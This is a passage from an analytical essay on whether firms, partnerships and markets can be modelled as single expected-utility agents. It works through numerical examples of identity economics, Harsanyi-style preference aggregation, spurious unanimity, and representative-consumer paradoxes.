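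Their main case is a manager who sells part of his own company. Suppose a grander office would cost the company 1,000 and be worth 700 to him. As sole owner, he does without it. Once he has sold half the shares, he bears only 500 of the cost, so he buys it. But investors foresee this. If the company is worth 100,000 without the office, they will pay 49,500 for half of it instead of 50,000. The manager ends up with 99,000 and an office worth 700 to him, which leaves him 300 worse off than if he had been able to promise not to buy it. He would therefore pay up to 300 for an auditor who made the promise believable.

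In Jensen and Meckling's account, only individual people have wishes. They conclude that the firm is a legal fiction that serves as a meeting point for contracts between individuals, and that its behaviour resembles that of a market. They think asking what the firm's objective function should be is as mistaken as describing the wheat market as a person with intentions. They also complain that earlier economists treated the firm as a black box that maximises profit, without explaining how people with conflicting aims produce that result. Neither theory, then, models both the firm and its members as agents. Gindis (2009) objects that the two dominant views in economics, theirs and one that treats the firm as a collection of assets, either deny that the firm exists or reduce it to the sum of its parts.

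Jensen and Meckling's answer seems right for a firm run by its only owner, since "the firm wants loyal employees" just means that the owner wants them. It is less satisfying for a company with thousands of shareholders. The company's loyalty scheme may outlast every shareholder and manager who approved it. An observer may predict that the scheme will last more easily by ascribing a lasting goal to the company than by tracing all the contracts.

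### A firm whose utility is made of its employees' utilities

A modeller who wants to keep the firm in the picture could build its utility function out of those of its members. This is natural for a workers' cooperative, and under certain conditions a group's utility has to be a weighted sum of its members' utilities. With equal weights, the firm's utility is:

U(firm) = ½ U(Mira) + ½ U(Tom)

Suppose Mira and Tom both have dull jobs, which they rate at 4, and would rate interesting jobs at 10. The firm can redesign the jobs, which gives it a utility of 10. Or it can leave the jobs alone and run a training programme after which Mira and Tom rate dull work at 12. Training gives the firm a utility of 12, so it would rather make its employees easier to please than improve their jobs. If nothing limits how far training can raise the ratings, the firm has no best option, because it could always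 raise them further.

As with Ruth, ratings from before and after the change may not be comparable. We therefore scale Mira's ratings so that her favourite job always gets 10. After the training, her favourite job is the dull one, so training her and redesigning the jobs both give the firm 10. The firm has no reason to redesign the jobs if the training is even slightly cheaper.

Loyalty makes the circularity explicit. Suppose a loyal employee cares about the firm's utility as well as her own job, with a weight L that measures how loyal she is:

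U(Mira) = (value of her job) + L × U(firm)

Tom's utility has the same form. The firm's utility depends on Mira's, which depends on the firm's. If both jobs are worth 4, the equations give U(firm) = 4 / (1 − L). The firm's utility is 4 without loyalty (L = 0), 8 with L = 0.5, and 40 with L = 0.9, although nobody's job has changed. With L = 1 the equations have no solution. If the jobs are unpleasant and worth −4 each, raising L from 0 to 0.5 lowers the firm's utility from −4 to −8, because each employee now minds that the firm is doing badly.

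The model contains a firm that wants more loyal employees, at least when their jobs are pleasant. But the firm wants them because of how the modeller defined its utility, and loyalty need not make anyone work harder, so this is not the instrumental goal Kulveit had in mind. Judging the training by the ratings Mira and Tom gave beforehand would stop the inflation, but it would bring back the problems with earlier preferences that arose in the case of the cult. The other solution is to give the firm a goal that doesn't depend on its employees' utilities.

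### Paying to change what workers want

The best-known model of this kind comes from the economists George Akerlof and Rachel Kranton. Their 2005 paper, *Identity and the Economics of Organizations*, begins with the first day at West Point, the US Army's academy for officers. New cadets strip to their underwear, have their hair cut off, put on uniforms and practise one salute until they get it exactly right. The Army is trying to change what the cadets want, so that they will share its goals and feel bad if they fall short as officers. Standard economic models cannot represent this change because they treat preferences as fixed.

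In their model, a worker chooses between high and low effort. High effort makes it more likely that the firm's revenue will be high. The firm can see its revenue but not her effort, so it can only motivate her by paying more when revenue is high. The worker is either an insider, who identifies with the firm and thinks she ought to make a high effort, or an outsider, who thinks she ought to do as little as possible. Her utility is:

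U = ln y − e + I_c − t_c |e*(c) − e|

Here y is her income, e is her effort, and c is her category, insider or outsider. I_c is the utility she gets from belonging to that category, e*(c) is the ideal effort for someone in it, and t_c is how much departing from that ideal bothers her. The logarithm means that each extra dollar is worth less to her than the last, so she also dislikes risky pay.

Suppose high effort is 0.4 and low effort is 0, and the chance of high revenue is 80 per cent with high effort and 40 per cent with low. Let t be 0.5 for both categories, so that departing from the ideal lowers the worker's utility by 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2, and let I be zero for both. The worker could get another job that is as good as being paid 100 a day for no effort.

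High effort raises the worker's chance of the higher wage by 0.4. The difference between the logarithms of the two wages must therefore be at least her net cost of effort divided by 0.4. For an insider the net cost is 0.4 − 0.2 = 0.2, because slacking would bother her. For an outsider it is 0.4 + 0.2 = 0.6, because working hard does. The firm must also pay enough overall to stop her leaving for the other job. The cheapest wages that meet both conditions are:

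| Worker | Pay when revenue is low | Pay when revenue is high | Average pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insider | 100 | 165 | 152 |
| Worker with no identity at stake | 67 | 182 | 159 |
| Outsider | 55 | 246 | 208 |

An insider costs the firm 56 a day less than an outsider. About 33 of this is because the firm no longer has to compensate her for acting against her own ideal. The other 23 comes from her steadier pay, since workers who dislike risk demand a higher average wage to accept pay that varies. Akerlof and Kranton identify both savings. If the worker stays for 200 days, the firm gains by turning her into an insider as long as this costs less than about 11,000.

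This lets us formalize Kulveit's sentence. The firm wants a worker to be more loyal if its profit when she is an insider, minus the cost of making her one, exceeds its profit when she is an outsider. The definition isn't circular, because profit doesn't include the worker's utility. Under this definition, the firm values loyalty only as a means to profit.

The firm pays the worker just enough to match the other job, so her utility is the same whether she is an insider earning 152 a day or an outsider earning 208. As with the cult, her utility function gives no grounds for objecting to the change, even though it cuts her pay by 56 a day.

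### Evidence that firms do this

Akerlof and Kranton's model implies that organisations should rely more on identity when it is easy to instil, when effort is hard to observe and when effort matters most at critical moments. All three conditions apply to armies. Recruits are often willing and live apart from civilians, and officers can't easily measure effort in battle. Military pay also varies much less by rank than corporate pay, but Akerlof and Kranton mention an explanation for this that doesn't depend on identity. The military doesn't hire senior officers from outside, so it has to pay enough at the bottom to attract people who might one day lead it.

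For civilian work, Akerlof and Kranton draw mostly on ethnographies and interviews. Mike, a steelworker, hates his job, occasionally puts a dent in the steel and gets into tavern brawls after work. Shirley, a photocopyist, keeps her temper with a rude lawyer because she takes pride in being one of her company's people. These cases illustrate the two categories well, but they don't show that an employer's spending moved anyone from one to the other. In a 1991 survey of Americans, 78 per cent of employees said their values were similar to their organisation's. Akerlof and Kranton accept that firms may have caused this similarity, or that workers may have chosen firms that shared their values or adopted the firm's values to feel consistent.

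Akerlof and Kranton also found that close supervision can backfire. In 1931, researchers at Western Electric watched a small group of workers who had settled on two telephone switches a day. When a strict inspector tried to push them, they sabotaged his work, output became erratic, and the company had to move him. Akerlof and Kranton therefore add a third category, the worker who identifies with her immediate work group and aims for a middling effort. They later built a formal model of this, in which a firm may earn more by supervising loosely, since workers who feel loyal to each other can cost less per unit of effort than workers who resent the firm.

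But they concede that behaviour in the work-group model looks the same as cooperation in a repeated game. Workers with ordinary, fixed preferences might keep to two switches a day because they expect their colleagues to punish them for making three. As with Ruth's evenings, the workers' choices alone don't show whether the group has changed what they want.

A recent field experiment gives better evidence that a company can profit by changing what its employees care about. In *Meaning at Work*, Ashraf, Bandiera and colleagues (2025) studied a multinational that runs a workshop called "Discover Your Purpose". They randomly chose which of 2,976 office workers in 14 countries to invite, and followed the workers for two years. Participants told each other about their childhoods, hardest challenges and successes, and tried to work out what gave their lives meaning and whether their jobs could provide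 it.

The invitation raised the share of employees who left the company each year from 13.2 per cent to about 16 per cent. It also cut the share who performed below standard by 2.6 percentage points, from about 10 per cent. Half of this improvement came from weak performers leaving and half from people doing better. Employees' stated priorities changed, and men became more likely to take parental leave. The company's return on the workshop was 3.8 per cent if the performance gains lasted one year and at least 72 per cent if they lasted two.

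This is not quite a test of Akerlof and Kranton's model, because the workshop asked employees to find their own purpose rather than adopt the company's. Ashraf and colleagues assume that an employee keeps her new purpose when she leaves, whereas an insider's identity is tied to one firm. Still, in both models the change makes effort less burdensome for the worker.

The experiment also gives reason to be cautious about the survey. Before the experiment began, the company already offered the workshop, and its best performers were the most likely to attend. Participants therefore stayed longer on average than other employees, even though the workshop made people more likely to leave. A company that only compared the two groups would have concluded that the workshop made people more loyal.

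### Where the firm's own goal comes from

Akerlof and Kranton's model captures much of the downward relation. It has a firm with a goal, a worker with a utility function, and a reason for the firm to pay to change that function. It avoids the impossible combinations of the three-player game, but only because its firm is the principal, who sets wages and collects profit. Replacing "firm" with "owner" throughout would not change any of the equations. The workers affect the firm's revenue, but they are not parts of the firm.

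On their first day at West Point, new cadets must salute an older cadet who went through the same training. The Army uses members it has already changed to change new ones. In Akerlof and Kranton's model, the firm pays to change its employees, but the model doesn't specify who carries out the change.

The model also leaves out how employees shape what the firm wants. An insider is someone who thinks she ought to act in the firm's interests, so the modeller needs to know those interests before he can say who is an insider. Akerlof and Kranton assume that the firm wants profit, which is reasonable when the workers are machinists and someone else sets the goals. But suppose Mira becomes an insider and then rises to run the company. She and the other managers may disagree about whether its interests lie in quick profits, growth or the quality of its products, and what they decide becomes its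 goal. To represent this, the model would need an upward relation from what employees want to what the firm wants. A training programme that changed the employees would then also change the goal by which the firm judges the programme, and the circularity would return.

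## Two partners who differ in both beliefs and wishes

Akerlof and Kranton took the firm's goal as given. A modeller who wants the goal to come from the members needs an aggregation rule. If she also accepts Kulveit's demand that group and members be objects of the same type, the rule has to turn several expected-utility maximisers into one, with a single probability for each state of the world and a single utility for each outcome. This kind of aggregation works well when the members hold the same beliefs but usually fails when they don't.

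Suppose Ann and Bob own a guesthouse and decide everything jointly. They are thinking of renovating it, and a railway station may open nearby. If they renovate and the station opens, the guesthouse will become a lively hotel, which Ann would love and Bob would hate. If they renovate and no station opens, it will become a quiet retreat, which Bob would love and Ann would hate. Both assign a value of 0 to leaving the building as it is.

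| Utility of renovating | Station opens | No station |
|---|---|---|
| Ann | 1 | −1 |
| Bob | −1 | 1 |
| Sum | 0 | 0 |

### Partners who share their beliefs

Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, gave conditions under which a group's utility has to be a weighted sum of its members' utilities. The members and the group must all rank risky options by expected utility, and they must all use the same probabilities. They must also satisfy the Pareto condition, which in its usual form requires the group to prefer whatever all its members prefer. A version about indifference is enough for the sum itself: if every member is indifferent between two options, so is the group. The usual form also rules out negative weights, as long as there is some pair of outcomes that all the members rank the same way. For Ann and Bob, the result is:

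U(group) = α U(Ann) + β U(Bob) + constant

To see why, suppose two options give Ann the same expected utility, and also give Bob the same expected utility. Both partners are indifferent between the options, so the partnership must be too. Its valuation of an option can therefore depend only on Ann's expected utility and Bob's. Now let a fair coin decide between any two options. Ann's expected utility is then halfway between its values for the two options, and so are Bob's and the partnership's. A biased coin gives a weighted average instead, with the coin's probabilities as the weights. The only functions of Ann's and Bob's expected utilities that behave this way are weighted sums plus a constant.

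If both partners think the station has a 60 per cent chance of opening, renovating is worth 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 to Ann and −0.2 to Bob. The partnership is indifferent if their wishes count equally, and it renovates if Ann's count double. An observer could work out the weights from the partnership's choices, much as she worked out the walker's utilities by noting when he took his umbrella.

The theorem doesn't determine the weights, though. Harsanyi's result covers one set of utility functions at a time, and different sets may come with different weights, as Baccelli and Pivato (2020) point out in *Philippe Mongin (1950-2020)*, their obituary of an economist and philosopher who worked on this problem for decades. If the guesthouse slowly turned Bob into someone who loves lively hotels, the theorem would guarantee a new weighted sum, but Bob's weight might change. Mongin and his co-authors later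 proved versions in which the weights stay fixed.

### Partners who disagree

Suppose instead that Ann puts the probability of the station opening at 0.9 and Bob puts it at 0.1. Renovating is now worth 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 to Ann. It is also worth 0.8 to Bob, because he is as confident that the station won't open as Ann is that it will.

Consider any option that gives Ann a utility of a₁ if the station opens and a₂ if it doesn't, and gives Bob b₁ and b₂. The reasoning behind Harsanyi's theorem still applies to the partners' expected utilities, so the partnership's valuation is:

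V = α(0.9a₁ + 0.1a₂) + β(0.1b₁ + 0.9b₂)

where α and β are not negative and not both zero. If the partnership is an expected-utility maximiser, it also has its own probability p for the station. Options whose outcome doesn't depend on the station show that its utility for an outcome is αa + βb. Its valuation must therefore also be:

V = p(αa₁ + βb₁) + (1 − p)(αa₂ + βb₂)

The two expressions have to match for every option. Comparing the terms in a₁ gives 0.9α = pα, so p is 0.9 unless Ann's weight is zero. Comparing the terms in b₁ gives 0.1β = pβ, so p is 0.1 unless Bob's weight is zero. Since p can't be both, one partner's weight must be zero. If it is Bob's, the partnership has Ann's beliefs and wishes, so a model of it predicts nothing that a model of Ann wouldn't.

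Comparing the terms one at a time assumes that the partners' utilities can vary separately. Each partner must care about something the other doesn't, such as a parking space for Ann's car. If they wanted exactly the same things, p could be any weighted average of 0.9 and 0.1. If they wanted exactly opposite things, the partnership could be surer than either of them. For instance, if Ann's weight were nineteen times Bob's, p would be 17/18, or about 0.94.

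Economists proved more general versions over the following decades. Hylland and Zeckhauser (1979), in *The Impossibility of Bayesian Group Decision Making with Separate Aggregation of Beliefs and Values*, assumed that a group's beliefs depend only on its members' beliefs, and its values only on their values. They also required the group to adopt any belief that all its members share and to satisfy the Pareto condition. The only rules that meet all these conditions copy the beliefs of one member, called a dictator. In 1989 Seidenfeld, Kadane and Schervish found that when two people differ in both probabilities and utilities, the only expected-utility preferences that preserve everything they agree on are the two people's own.

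Mongin (1995), in *Consistent Bayesian Aggregation*, worked in Savage's framework, where an observer derives both probabilities and utilities from choices. He assumed, roughly, that no member's beliefs or wishes are a mixture of the others'. The usual Pareto condition then makes one member a dictator. A stronger version, in which the group must also prefer an option if one member prefers it and no member prefers the alternative, leaves no solution. The dictator in these theorems may supply only the group's probabilities or only its utilities. According to *On the stability of utilitarian aggregation* (2025), Mongin showed in 1998 that one member supplies both if the members' probabilities are independent of each other in this sense and so are their utilities.

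The same paper studies the case where the conditions hold only approximately, which matters more for prediction. If Ann's and Bob's utilities never differ by more than 0.1 on any outcome, the equal-weight valuation is within 0.05 of the valuation of an expected-utility maximiser with Ann's wishes and a probability of 0.5. So when partners want nearly the same things, an observer can describe them as a single agent with little error, even if they disagree sharply about the railway. The error can be large when they differ a lot in both beliefs and wishes.

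### Approval for opposite reasons

Both partners sincerely approve of the renovation, Ann because she expects a lively hotel and Bob because he expects a quiet retreat. If their utilities are weighted equally, the partnership gains nothing whichever of them is right. If renovating also lowers each partner's utility by 0.1, each still expects to gain 0.7, so the Pareto condition requires the partnership to renovate, although the sum of the utilities is −0.2 with or without a station. No expected-utility maximiser with this utility function would renovate, whatever it believed about the station.

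Mongin (2015) named such agreements "spurious unanimity" in *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle*, written in 1997. His example is a poor country deciding whether to let an international organisation build it a bridge to a richer neighbour. One group of citizens wants the bridge because they expect it to bring in foreign goods and techniques and end a way of life they see as backward. The rest want it because they expect it to bring a little convenience and leave that way of life alone. Mongin argues that their unanimity gives the organisation no reason to pay for the bridge.

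Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler (2004), in *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes*, give the example of two gentlemen considering a duel. Each values winning at 1, not fighting at 0 and dying at −5, so he will fight if he thinks his chance of winning is above five in six. If both think so, both prefer the duel, though at least one of them is badly wrong and their utilities add up to −4 whoever wins. Conflicting beliefs can also produce agreement in votes on voting rules. In an example from *Robust Voting under Uncertainty* (2025), supporters and opponents of an amendment all back a two-thirds rule, because each side believes it has more than two-thirds of the voters.

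Even small disagreements can produce such cases. Suppose Ann thinks the station will open with probability 0.6 and Bob with probability 0.55, and both agree that a spinner has a 0.87 probability of landing on red. Ann gives "the station opens and the spinner lands on red" a probability of 0.52, while Bob gives it 0.48. At even stakes, she will bet on it and he will bet against it. Mongin shows that in Savage's framework, any difference in beliefs produces infinitely many such agreements if the members also rank some pair of outcomes in opposite orders.

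Mongin's case against the Pareto condition is that a bare preference doesn't give a policymaker a reason to act, so she has to look at why people have it. If their reasons contradict each other and she has no principle for choosing between them, their preferences give her no reason to act. Mongin doesn't conclude that she should reject the bridge. Gilboa and colleagues likewise don't claim that the duel should not take place, only that society shouldn't justify it by pointing to the duellists' agreement.

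Predicting what Ann and Bob will do with the guesthouse is a different task from that of Mongin's policymaker. They own the business, both want to renovate, and nobody else has a say, so they will probably renovate. The Pareto condition gets this right, and an observer who models the partnership with the summed utilities gets it wrong. So an argument that the agreement carries no moral weight doesn't justify dropping the condition from a predictive model.

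### Limiting which agreements count

Gilboa and colleagues apply the condition only to lotteries, their term for options where all members agree on the probability of each outcome. If every member is indifferent between two lotteries, the group must be too. They prove that this holds exactly when the group's probabilities are a linear combination of the members' probabilities and its utility is a linear combination of the members' utilities. The weights for beliefs and for wishes can differ. If Bob used to work for the railway, the partnership could rely mainly on his forecast and still give both partners' wishes equal weight.

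With equal weights on the partners' beliefs and on their wishes, the partnership gives the station a probability of 0.5 and values renovating at 0. It maximises expected utility, and neither partner is a dictator. But as Billot and Vergopoulos (2014) observe, the group may contradict its members' unanimous preference. If renovating costs each partner 0.1, the partnership refuses a renovation that both partners want.

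Agreement on probabilities is not always a good guide either. Mongin describes an urn with many black balls and a few white ones, say one in ten. Ann and Bob each draw a ball in private and put it back, and an observer asks them how likely it is that the number of white balls drawn is even. If Ann drew white, she thinks the number is even only if Bob also drew white, so she answers 0.1. If she drew black, she answers 0.9. If both answer 0.1, the observer can infer that both drew white, so the number is certainly even.

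The partners can now take a bet that pays the partnership 9 if the number is even and costs it 1 if it is odd. At a probability of 0.1 the bet is worth nothing to either partner, assuming each cares only about the partnership's money and values every unit equally. Both are indifferent and agree on the odds, so the restricted condition makes the partnership indifferent too, although the bet is certain to pay 9. *Bayesian social aggregation* (2024) raises this kind of objection in general form, arguing that the restricted condition can force a group to adopt preferences that every member would give up if they pooled what they know. The paper adds that a planner who knows enough about the members' beliefs to apply the condition already knows enough to pool their information for them.

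Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler (2013), in *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance*, argue that beliefs, unlike tastes, can be wrong, so an agreement should count only if some single belief would justify everyone's preference. Renovating fails this test because Ann would prefer it only if the station's probability were above 0.5, and Bob only if it were below. If the partner who got their dream guesthouse gained 3 instead of 1, the agreement would pass, since at 0.5 each would expect to gain 1. *Utilitarian Aggregation with Heterogeneous Beliefs* requires members to keep their preference under every belief that the group considers reasonable. Even with the larger gain, Ann would expect to lose 0.6 if she used Bob's probability, so the agreement wouldn't count. This stricter condition is equivalent to averaging beliefs and wishes separately.

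*Individual Sovereignty and Other-Regarding Preferences* (Mori, 2026) considers members who care about what happens to each other. It assumes that each member's utility is the sum of a part about her own situation and a part about everyone else's. In place of the Pareto condition, it requires the group to defer to a member when two options differ only in what happens to her. It follows that the group's utility is a weighted sum of only the self-regarding parts. A modified condition covers members with different beliefs, and makes the group's probabilities a combination of theirs with weights that add up to one.

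This would stop the inflation in the firm whose employees' loyalty raised its utility from 4 to 40. Concern for others can affect how much weight each employee gets but adds nothing to the total, so if the weights stay equal, the firm's utility stays at 4. But Mori gives up the Pareto condition even where beliefs agree. Suppose taking a month off would lower each partner's utility by 1, and seeing the other rest would raise it by 2. Each would gain 1 if both took the month off, so both want that. Mori's group would refuse because it counts only the two losses.

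### Giving up expected utility for the group

A modeller can instead keep the full Pareto condition and let the group be a different kind of agent from its members. Loosening the axioms alone achieves little. Zuber (2015), in *Harsanyi's theorem without the sure-thing principle*, allowed a wide class of preferences that includes many rival theories of choice under uncertainty, but the impossibility remained unless everyone, including the group, maximised expected utility with the same beliefs.

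Letting the group leave some options unranked helps only a little. Nakamura (2025), in *When is it (im)possible to respect all individuals' preferences under uncertainty?*, proves that such a group still has to ignore someone unless there is a probability distribution that all members consider most plausible. Kurata and Nakamura (2025), in *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions*, show that even people with identical uncertainty can agree for opposite reasons. In their example, two politicians both consider any probability from 0.2 to 0.8 reasonable for some event. A reform would give one of them 30 if the event happens and −70 if it doesn't, and the other the reverse. Neither can say that the status quo, worth 0, is at least as good as the reform, since each expects a gain of 10 at the probability in that range that suits them best. Yet their utilities from the reform add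 up to −40 whether or not the event happens. If the group must respect shared reluctance like this, only one politician's wishes can count.

In *Aggregation of Bayesian preferences*, Ceron and Vergopoulos (2017) propose a compromise in which the group values an option by mixing the weighted sum of its members' expected utilities with an expected utility of its own. For the renovation that costs each partner 0.1, the weighted sum is 1.4 and the group's own expected utility is −0.2, so the partnership renovates if the members' sum gets more than an eighth of the weight in the mixture. An observer could fit that fraction to the partnership's behaviour, but she would then not be describing an expected-utility maximiser.

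One could also use the formula V as it stands, weighting each partner's expected utility without a common probability. Critch and Russell (2017), in *Servant of Many Masters*, studied what this requires of an agent, such as a robot or a corporation, that acts repeatedly on behalf of several people. In their example, a robot will divide a cake between two people. One is 90 per cent sure that the cake is red and the other is 90 per cent sure that it is green. Each values a whole cake at 30, half at 20 and none at 0. If the robot always splits the cake in half, each gets 20. If it promises the whole cake to whoever is right about the colour, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27, so both prefer the bet.

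A robot that gives the two people fixed, equal weights cannot carry out this plan. Once it sees the cake, a split is worth ½ × 20 + ½ × 20 = 20 and giving the whole cake to either person is worth 15, so it splits the cake. Critch and Russell prove that no other fixed weights work either. To serve both people as well as possible, as each of them judges it, the robot has to multiply each person's weight by the probability that person gave to what it observes. After it sees a red cake, the weights are 0.9 and 0.1, so giving everything to the person who expected red is worth 27, while a split is worth 20. An earlier paper, *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (2017), derives the same rule and shows that it reduces to Harsanyi's fixed weights when everyone makes the same predictions.

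If the guesthouse worked like this, the opening of the station would give Ann nine times Bob's say in every later decision, including the breakfast menu. Bob accepted this in advance because he expected to win, but he now has good reason to renegotiate. Only the station's opening caused the shift, but an observer who assumed that the partnership had a fixed utility function would conclude that it had stopped caring about Bob.

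Critch and Russell also show that the robot's plan is optimal for a single imaginary agent. This agent believes that a coin toss has settled which person's whole picture of the situation is correct, and it uses that person's utility function. In that sense the group is an expected-utility maximiser. Unlike its members, however, it does not have one utility for each outcome, because its utility for an outcome also depends on who is right about the cake.

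### Averaging beliefs and learning

Averaging the partners' beliefs separately from their wishes gives the partnership a probability of 0.5, but this average can conflict with Bayes' rule when the partners learn something new. Suppose the railway company starts to buy land, which both partners consider twice as likely if it is going to open a station. By Bayes' rule, Ann's probability rises from 0.9 to 0.95 and Bob's from 0.1 to 0.18, for an average of about 0.56. Applying Bayes' rule to the partnership's own 0.5 would instead give 0.67. An observer who updates the partnership's earlier probability would therefore get a different answer from one who asks the partners again and averages their new beliefs.

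Dietrich (2021), in *Fully Bayesian Aggregation*, proves that a group can both maximise expected utility at each moment and follow Bayes' rule over time, but only if it averages its members' values in the ordinary way and their beliefs geometrically (logarithmic pooling). In the example, geometric averaging gives 0.5 before the news and 0.67 after it. His theorem assumes only a minimal Pareto condition, so such a partnership could still turn down a renovation that both partners want.

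All these rules take the members' beliefs as fixed inputs, but partners usually talk to each other. If Ann and Bob told each other their answers about the urn, each would realise that the other had drawn a white ball and change their answer from 0.1 to 1. Harsanyi's theorem would then apply to them again. Critch and Russell assume that the two people already know each other's opinions about the cake and still disagree. Whether the guesthouse is more like the urn or the cake depends on why Ann and Bob disagree about the station. If Bob has seen the railway's accounts and Ann has spoken to the mayor, a conversation might be enough to make them a single agent.

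## A market described as a single agent

Economists regularly describe millions of people as one agent. Many models of a national economy contain a "representative consumer", an imaginary person who has the whole population's income and buys exactly what the population buys in total. The idea appeals to economists because they have a good model of one person maximising utility within a budget. *Consumer Choice Over Shopping Baskets* (2025) notes that it remains common among researchers who estimate demand. The simplest version involves no uncertainty, so it avoids the differences in belief that caused trouble at the guesthouse. Even so, a population often doesn't behave like one person. Even when it does behave like one, that person may want the opposite of what everyone in the population wants.

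### When total demand looks like one person's

Suppose Cleo and Dan are the only consumers of bread and wine. Cleo spends 80 per cent of any income on bread and Dan spends 20 per cent. If each has an income of 50, they spend 40 + 10 = 50 on bread, the same as one person with an income of 100 who spends half of it on bread. If 30 of Dan's income then goes to Cleo, prices and total income stay the same, so one person with fixed tastes would still spend 50 on bread, but Cleo and Dan now spend 64 + 4 = 68.

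In 1953 the economist William Gorman worked out that redistribution never affects total demand when everyone, rich or poor, would divide an extra dollar between the goods in the same way. *Beyond the Mean* (2024) puts this condition geometrically, as a requirement that the lines showing what each consumer buys as her income grows be straight and parallel. Real people don't shop like this, and Sandomirskiy and Ushchev (2024), in *The geometry of consumer preference aggregation*, think it fair to say that Gorman's representative almost never exists. Jackson and Yariv, in *The Non-Existence of Representative Agents*, looked for a representative whose preferences have the same structure as those of the people she represents, which is close to Kulveit's same-type requirement. They found that one exists only under strong restrictions, for example that each person's utility is linear in what they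 receive, so that a tenth loaf is worth as much as the first.

More populations have a representative if her tastes may depend on who has the money. Cleo and Dan each buy bread and wine in the same proportions at any income. For consumers like them, Sandomirskiy and Ushchev explain, a representative always exists as long as each person's share of total income stays fixed. To find her, one takes the logarithm of what it costs each consumer to reach a given utility, and averages these with weights equal to the income shares. Leaving out constants, this is

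Cleo: 0.8 log(price of bread) + 0.2 log(price of wine)

Dan: 0.2 log(price of bread) + 0.8 log(price of wine)

With equal incomes, the average has weights of 0.5 and 0.5, which describes someone who spends half her income on bread. After the transfer, the weights are 0.68 and 0.32.

Income shares rarely stay fixed, though, because people get their income by selling what they own, and prices change. Suppose Cleo owns 50 loaves, Dan owns 50 bottles, and loaves and bottles both sell for 1. If the price of bread doubles, Cleo's income rises to 100 and Dan's stays at 50. Cleo now spends 80 on bread and Dan spends 10, which together is 60 per cent of their joint income. An analyst who fitted a representative consumer before the price rise would have predicted 75, or 50 per cent. Kirman (1992), in *Whom or What Does the Representative Individual Represent?*, warns that policy changes have the same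 effect, since many of them are meant to affect some people more than others.

In the 1970s Hugo Sonnenschein, Rolf Mantel and Gérard Debreu studied excess demand, which is what people want to buy minus what they already have, in markets where people live off what they own. If every consumer is an ordinary utility maximiser, total excess demand changes continuously with prices, has a total value of zero, and depends only on relative prices. Debreu proved that any function with these three properties is the total excess demand of some group of utility maximisers, at least as long as no price gets too close to zero. According to Kirman, this remains true even if everyone has the same preferences and almost the same income.

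So an observer who knows that all the members are rational still knows very little about whether the group will look rational. A group can also look rational without rational members. Kirman describes a result by Jean-Michel Grandmont in which consumers' tastes are so spread out that total demand becomes well behaved, though the individuals need only stay within their budgets and don't have to maximise anything. The intentional stance could then work for the market even if it fails for the people in it.

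### A representative who disagrees with everyone

Kirman then uses a diagram with two consumers and two situations to consider the favourable case, where a representative consumer exists and buys exactly what the group buys. The following numbers show the same pattern for Eva and Finn, who always have equal incomes.

| | Bread costs 1, wine costs 1, each has 10 | Bread costs 2, wine costs 1, each has 16 |
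|---|---|---|
| Eva buys | 8 loaves, 2 bottles | 5 loaves, 6 bottles |
| Finn buys | 6 loaves, 4 bottles | 4 loaves, 8 bottles |
| Total | 14 loaves, 6 bottles | 9 loaves, 14 bottles |

Suppose Finn and Eva both prefer the second situation. Finn's choices reveal this, because he could still afford his old shopping, which would cost exactly 16 at the new prices, but he buys something else. Eva can't afford her old shopping, which would cost 18, so her choices don't reveal which situation she prefers. We assume that she would rather have five loaves and six bottles than eight loaves and two bottles.

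The representative buys 14 loaves and 6 bottles in the first situation, and 9 loaves and 14 bottles in the second. In the first she has 20 to spend, and the second bundle would cost 23. In the second she has 32, and the first bundle would cost 34. She can't afford the other bundle in either situation, so her choices are consistent with her preferring either one. We can therefore give her preferences that favour the first situation. Her purchases then match total demand in both situations, but she prefers the first, which Eva and Finn both reject.

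The contradiction can persist even if an observer knows what the group would buy at every combination of prices and income, which is enough to work out the representative's whole ranking. Jerison (1997), in *Nonrepresentative Representative Consumers*, constructed an example in which two consumers have equal incomes and the price of one of two goods doubles. Each consumer would need 75 per cent more income to be as well off as before. The representative, who matches their total demand at all prices and incomes, would need only 12 per cent more. If incomes rise by 40 per cent when the price doubles, both consumers are worse off but the representative is better off.

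The observer works out that the representative needs 12 per cent by adding up many small steps. If the group buys 100 loaves and the price rises by one cent, the representative needs about 100 cents to stay as well off. The observer adds this to the representative's income, looks up what the group would now buy, and repeats the calculation for the next cent. The 100 cents would also compensate the real consumers if each of them received one cent for every loaf she buys. But their incomes are always equal, so each receives 50 cents. Someone who buys 60 loaves ends up 10 cents short, and someone who buys 40 ends up 10 cents ahead. What they buy at the next step depends on these gains and losses as well as on the new price. The observer sees only the group's total purchases, and treats any change in them as the representative's response to the price.

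Jerison expresses the error as an equation:

S(group) = Σ S(member) − C

S measures how purchases respond to small price changes when the buyer receives just enough extra income to afford her old purchases. If income shares are fixed, C depends on how far members who buy more of a good would also spend more of an extra dollar on it. C is zero if all members have the same demand and income.

In his example the errors accumulate. As soon as a consumer falls slightly below her original standard of living, she sharply reduces her purchases of the more expensive good. Total demand drops, so the observer adds less income at the next step. This leaves the consumers further behind, and they cut their purchases again.

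The representative can depart from the members only so far. Suppose the group bought one bundle when it could have bought another with money to spare. Then at least one member could have afforded her own part of the other bundle with money to spare, so she must prefer the situation she was in. Jerison concludes that the representative never contradicts every member about a choice the group has made directly in this way. The contradictions arise only between situations that the observer ranks indirectly, through others in between.

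The representative's utility function accurately summarises what the group buys, but it can violate the Pareto condition in Harsanyi's theorem even though the members agree on all the facts. Economists distinguish a positive representative consumer, who reproduces total demand, from a normative one, whose preferences are also informative about the population's welfare. *Beyond the Mean* notes that a positive representative consumer can exist under much weaker conditions than Gorman's.

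Kirman thinks the representative consumer deserves "a decent burial", but Jerison thinks that would go too far. His large discrepancy requires a good that people buy more of when its price rises, which is rare. With the preferences macroeconomists usually assume, the real consumers in his examples needed at most about 3.4 per cent more income than the representative did. National spending data also rarely violate the axioms a single consumer would satisfy.

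A group can avoid the contradiction if it divides its income, at all prices, to maximise a welfare function that increases with each member's utility. It then behaves like one consumer who never opposes the members' unanimous preferences. Jerison (2023), in *Social welfare and the unrepresentative representative consumer*, shows that a population can also behave like one consumer when its distribution of income maximises no such function. Finding that a market behaves like a single agent is therefore no evidence that it serves the people in it.

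### A committee whose members hold vetoes

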